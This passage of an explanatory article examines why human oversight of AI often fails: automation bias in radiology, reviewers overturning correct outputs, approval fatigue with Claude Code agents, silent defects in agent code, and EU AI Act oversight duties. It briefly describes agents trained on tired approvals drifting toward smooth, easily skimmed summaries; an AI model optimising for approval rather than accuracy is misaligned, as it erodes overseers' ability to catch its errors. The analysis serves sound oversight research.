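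Automation bias can also lead a careful supervisor to accept an output that should be questioned. Paying closer attention would have helped in Tempe, but it may not help a supervisor who finds a machine's wrong answer convincing.

### When checking adds errors

Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as when a stopped Waymo drove past a school bus on a remote helper's advice. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer fixes 6 of them but wrongly overturns 1% of the 990 correct ones. That adds about 10 new errors, so about 14 outputs are wrong after the review, compared with 10 before it.

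The same reviewer would be useful with a weaker system. In the table, the reviewer is assumed to always fix 60% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct outputs.

| Errors before review | Errors fixed | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 200 | 120 | 8 | 88 |

With 10 errors, the review avoids adding errors overall only if the reviewer overturns no more than 6 of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.6%. If a company improves its system but leaves the review unchanged, the review can therefore stop helping. In practice this may happen sooner, because a reviewer who rarely sees an error is likely to catch a smaller share of them.

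The calculation weights all errors equally, but some are often more serious than others. If overturning a correct output only delays it by a day, ten such mistakes may be worth making to catch six errors that would have hurt someone.

### People and machines together

Experiments confirm that adding a person doesn't reliably improve on a good system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

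The table shows the pooled results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| People, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |

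The tools helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment in the collection, which used the same set-up for several tasks, people spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

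Organisations mostly automate decisions that a machine makes better than their staff. In these experiments, giving a human the final say on such decisions made them less accurate. A later trial outside this collection is consistent with this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors in the trial who could use GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%.

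The pooled results varied widely between experiments, though, and many of the tasks were artificial. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so that people and software each did the parts they were better at. The average effect in those three was slightly positive, but far too uncertain to show a gain. The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which software chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist, is better evidence that dividing the work this way can help.

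The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the collection and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the machine. When the AI explained its answers and participants learned the outcomes, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = +0.30, with an interval that includes zero). They did clearly worse than the better one alone when participants got explanations but didn't learn the outcomes (g = −0.31).

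No study in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. If Berger and colleagues are right, how well human supervisors catch errors depends a good deal on the job. A warehouse worker finds out within minutes whether a parcel fitted the box, but a radiologist may wait two years to learn that a mammogram showed an early cancer.

### Misled by a wrong suggestion

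Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much wrong suggestions can sway experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was an AI system's, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

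| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

In the experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right much less often when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment doesn't measure how many cancers automation bias causes doctors to miss in practice. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, and a real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

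*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which the same nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, with and without AI software. The software raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the software, but in only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times.

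Experience seems to protect people somewhat, but teaching them about the danger may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Does the skill fade?

If experience is the best protection, it matters whether doctors who work with AI keep their skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

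*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot, as Bainbridge would expect. But the study wasn't randomized, so the people examined without the software afterwards may have differed from those examined before. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, because a single before-and-after study can't show how large or lasting the effect is. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the report of a Norwegian trial, notes that there is still little evidence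 on whether doctors improve or lose skill over time, and that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on how much the software helps.

Losing a skill is a problem if the doctor has to judge the software's work or carry on when the software is down. It is not always a problem, and few people regret that accountants can no longer add long columns in their heads.

### Checking an agent's work

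A supervisor has much more to check in an AI agent's work than in a single rating. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six small Python functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

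Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily dealt with the defects that the tests exposed. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that gap is the time it takes to repair a defect, so it doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more defects.

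A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence on its own, though it fits older research on vigilance.

One remedy is to show people more clearly what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In their first study, twelve employees of a large technology company used the agent's standard display, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

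The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason for designers not to assume that transparency will solve the problem.

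Supervisors may perform better or worse in laboratory tasks than they do at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that research on real settings is only beginning.

### Approving what agents do

Anthropic's widely used coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

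A high approval rate could just mean that nearly all the commands are safe. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate model that automatically screens for destructive or irreversible actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

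The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check let through. Adding a human after the check would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and went on to make the automated check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose database is at stake. And the block rate doesn't show how many harmless commands the check stops.

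Users had already been moving away from approving each step. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share exceeds 40% after about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

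So experienced users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed. That could be better supervision, because people have to notice something to interrupt, but can click "approve" without noticing anything. It could also mean that they give the agent harder work, or that interrupting is the only way left to correct it.

### What the law asks of overseers

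Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on a human supervisor. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or serves as a safety component of a medical device. It usually doesn't cover a coding agent in an ordinary office, and it wouldn't cover the apple sorter.

Article 14 mainly applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls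 the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

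In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them, so the promised protection is largely missing. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human overseer reassures the public and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

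Article 14 is somewhat stronger than a rule that a human must sign every decision, because it puts the burden on the designer and mentions automation bias by name. But it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and the evidence from trained doctors suggests that awareness is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for describing what overseers must be able to do with little discussion of whether they realistically can.

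### Redesigning the supervisor's job

Mitchell and Ghosh of Hugging Face and Passi of the research institute Data & Society apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next supervisor's job harder.

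Their proposals fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's; the agent stops before consequential steps |
| Decision design | Fixed limits on what the agent may do alone; related changes arrive in one batch; machines check whatever needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors; a warning if review times fall while approvals stay high |
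| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in spotting typical mistakes |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Role design | Supervisors with expertise who gain nothing by approving; no targets for volume |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on a supervisor's judgement in the moment, which may already be failing. But they also have considerable drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much. Bainbridge had warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid this problem only if supervisors know that some errors are planted.

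One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The experiments give the objection some support, at least when people see their results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of that rise.

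The paper is a position paper and doesn't test its six groups of proposals together. Each group takes time, which reduces the savings that led the company to use an agent.

### Where review is cheap

Supervision works best where a person can check the result quickly and undo a mistake. A shop owner can compare an agent's sales total with the bank statement in a minute, although adding up the orders by hand would take all afternoon. If the agent saved its corrections in a copy of the order file, the owner can still discard them a week later. The owner then doesn't have to catch an error before it takes effect, and after a false alarm the agent only has to spend a few minutes redoing the job.

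Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, need a check beforehand. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently read the plans. An agent that asks about a few important decisions and leaves routine commands to an automated check probably makes better use of its supervisor than one that asks about everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

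Companies disagree about whether humans should approve the changes AI agents make to live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 140 of its readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for such changes rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The respondents chose to take part and differed between the two months, so the size of the change is uncertain. Of those who test their AI systems before release, 61% had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

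If a process can fail within seconds, no redesign of the supervisor's job will give a person time to work out what is happening, so the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge recommended that plants shut down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. She argued that if engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.
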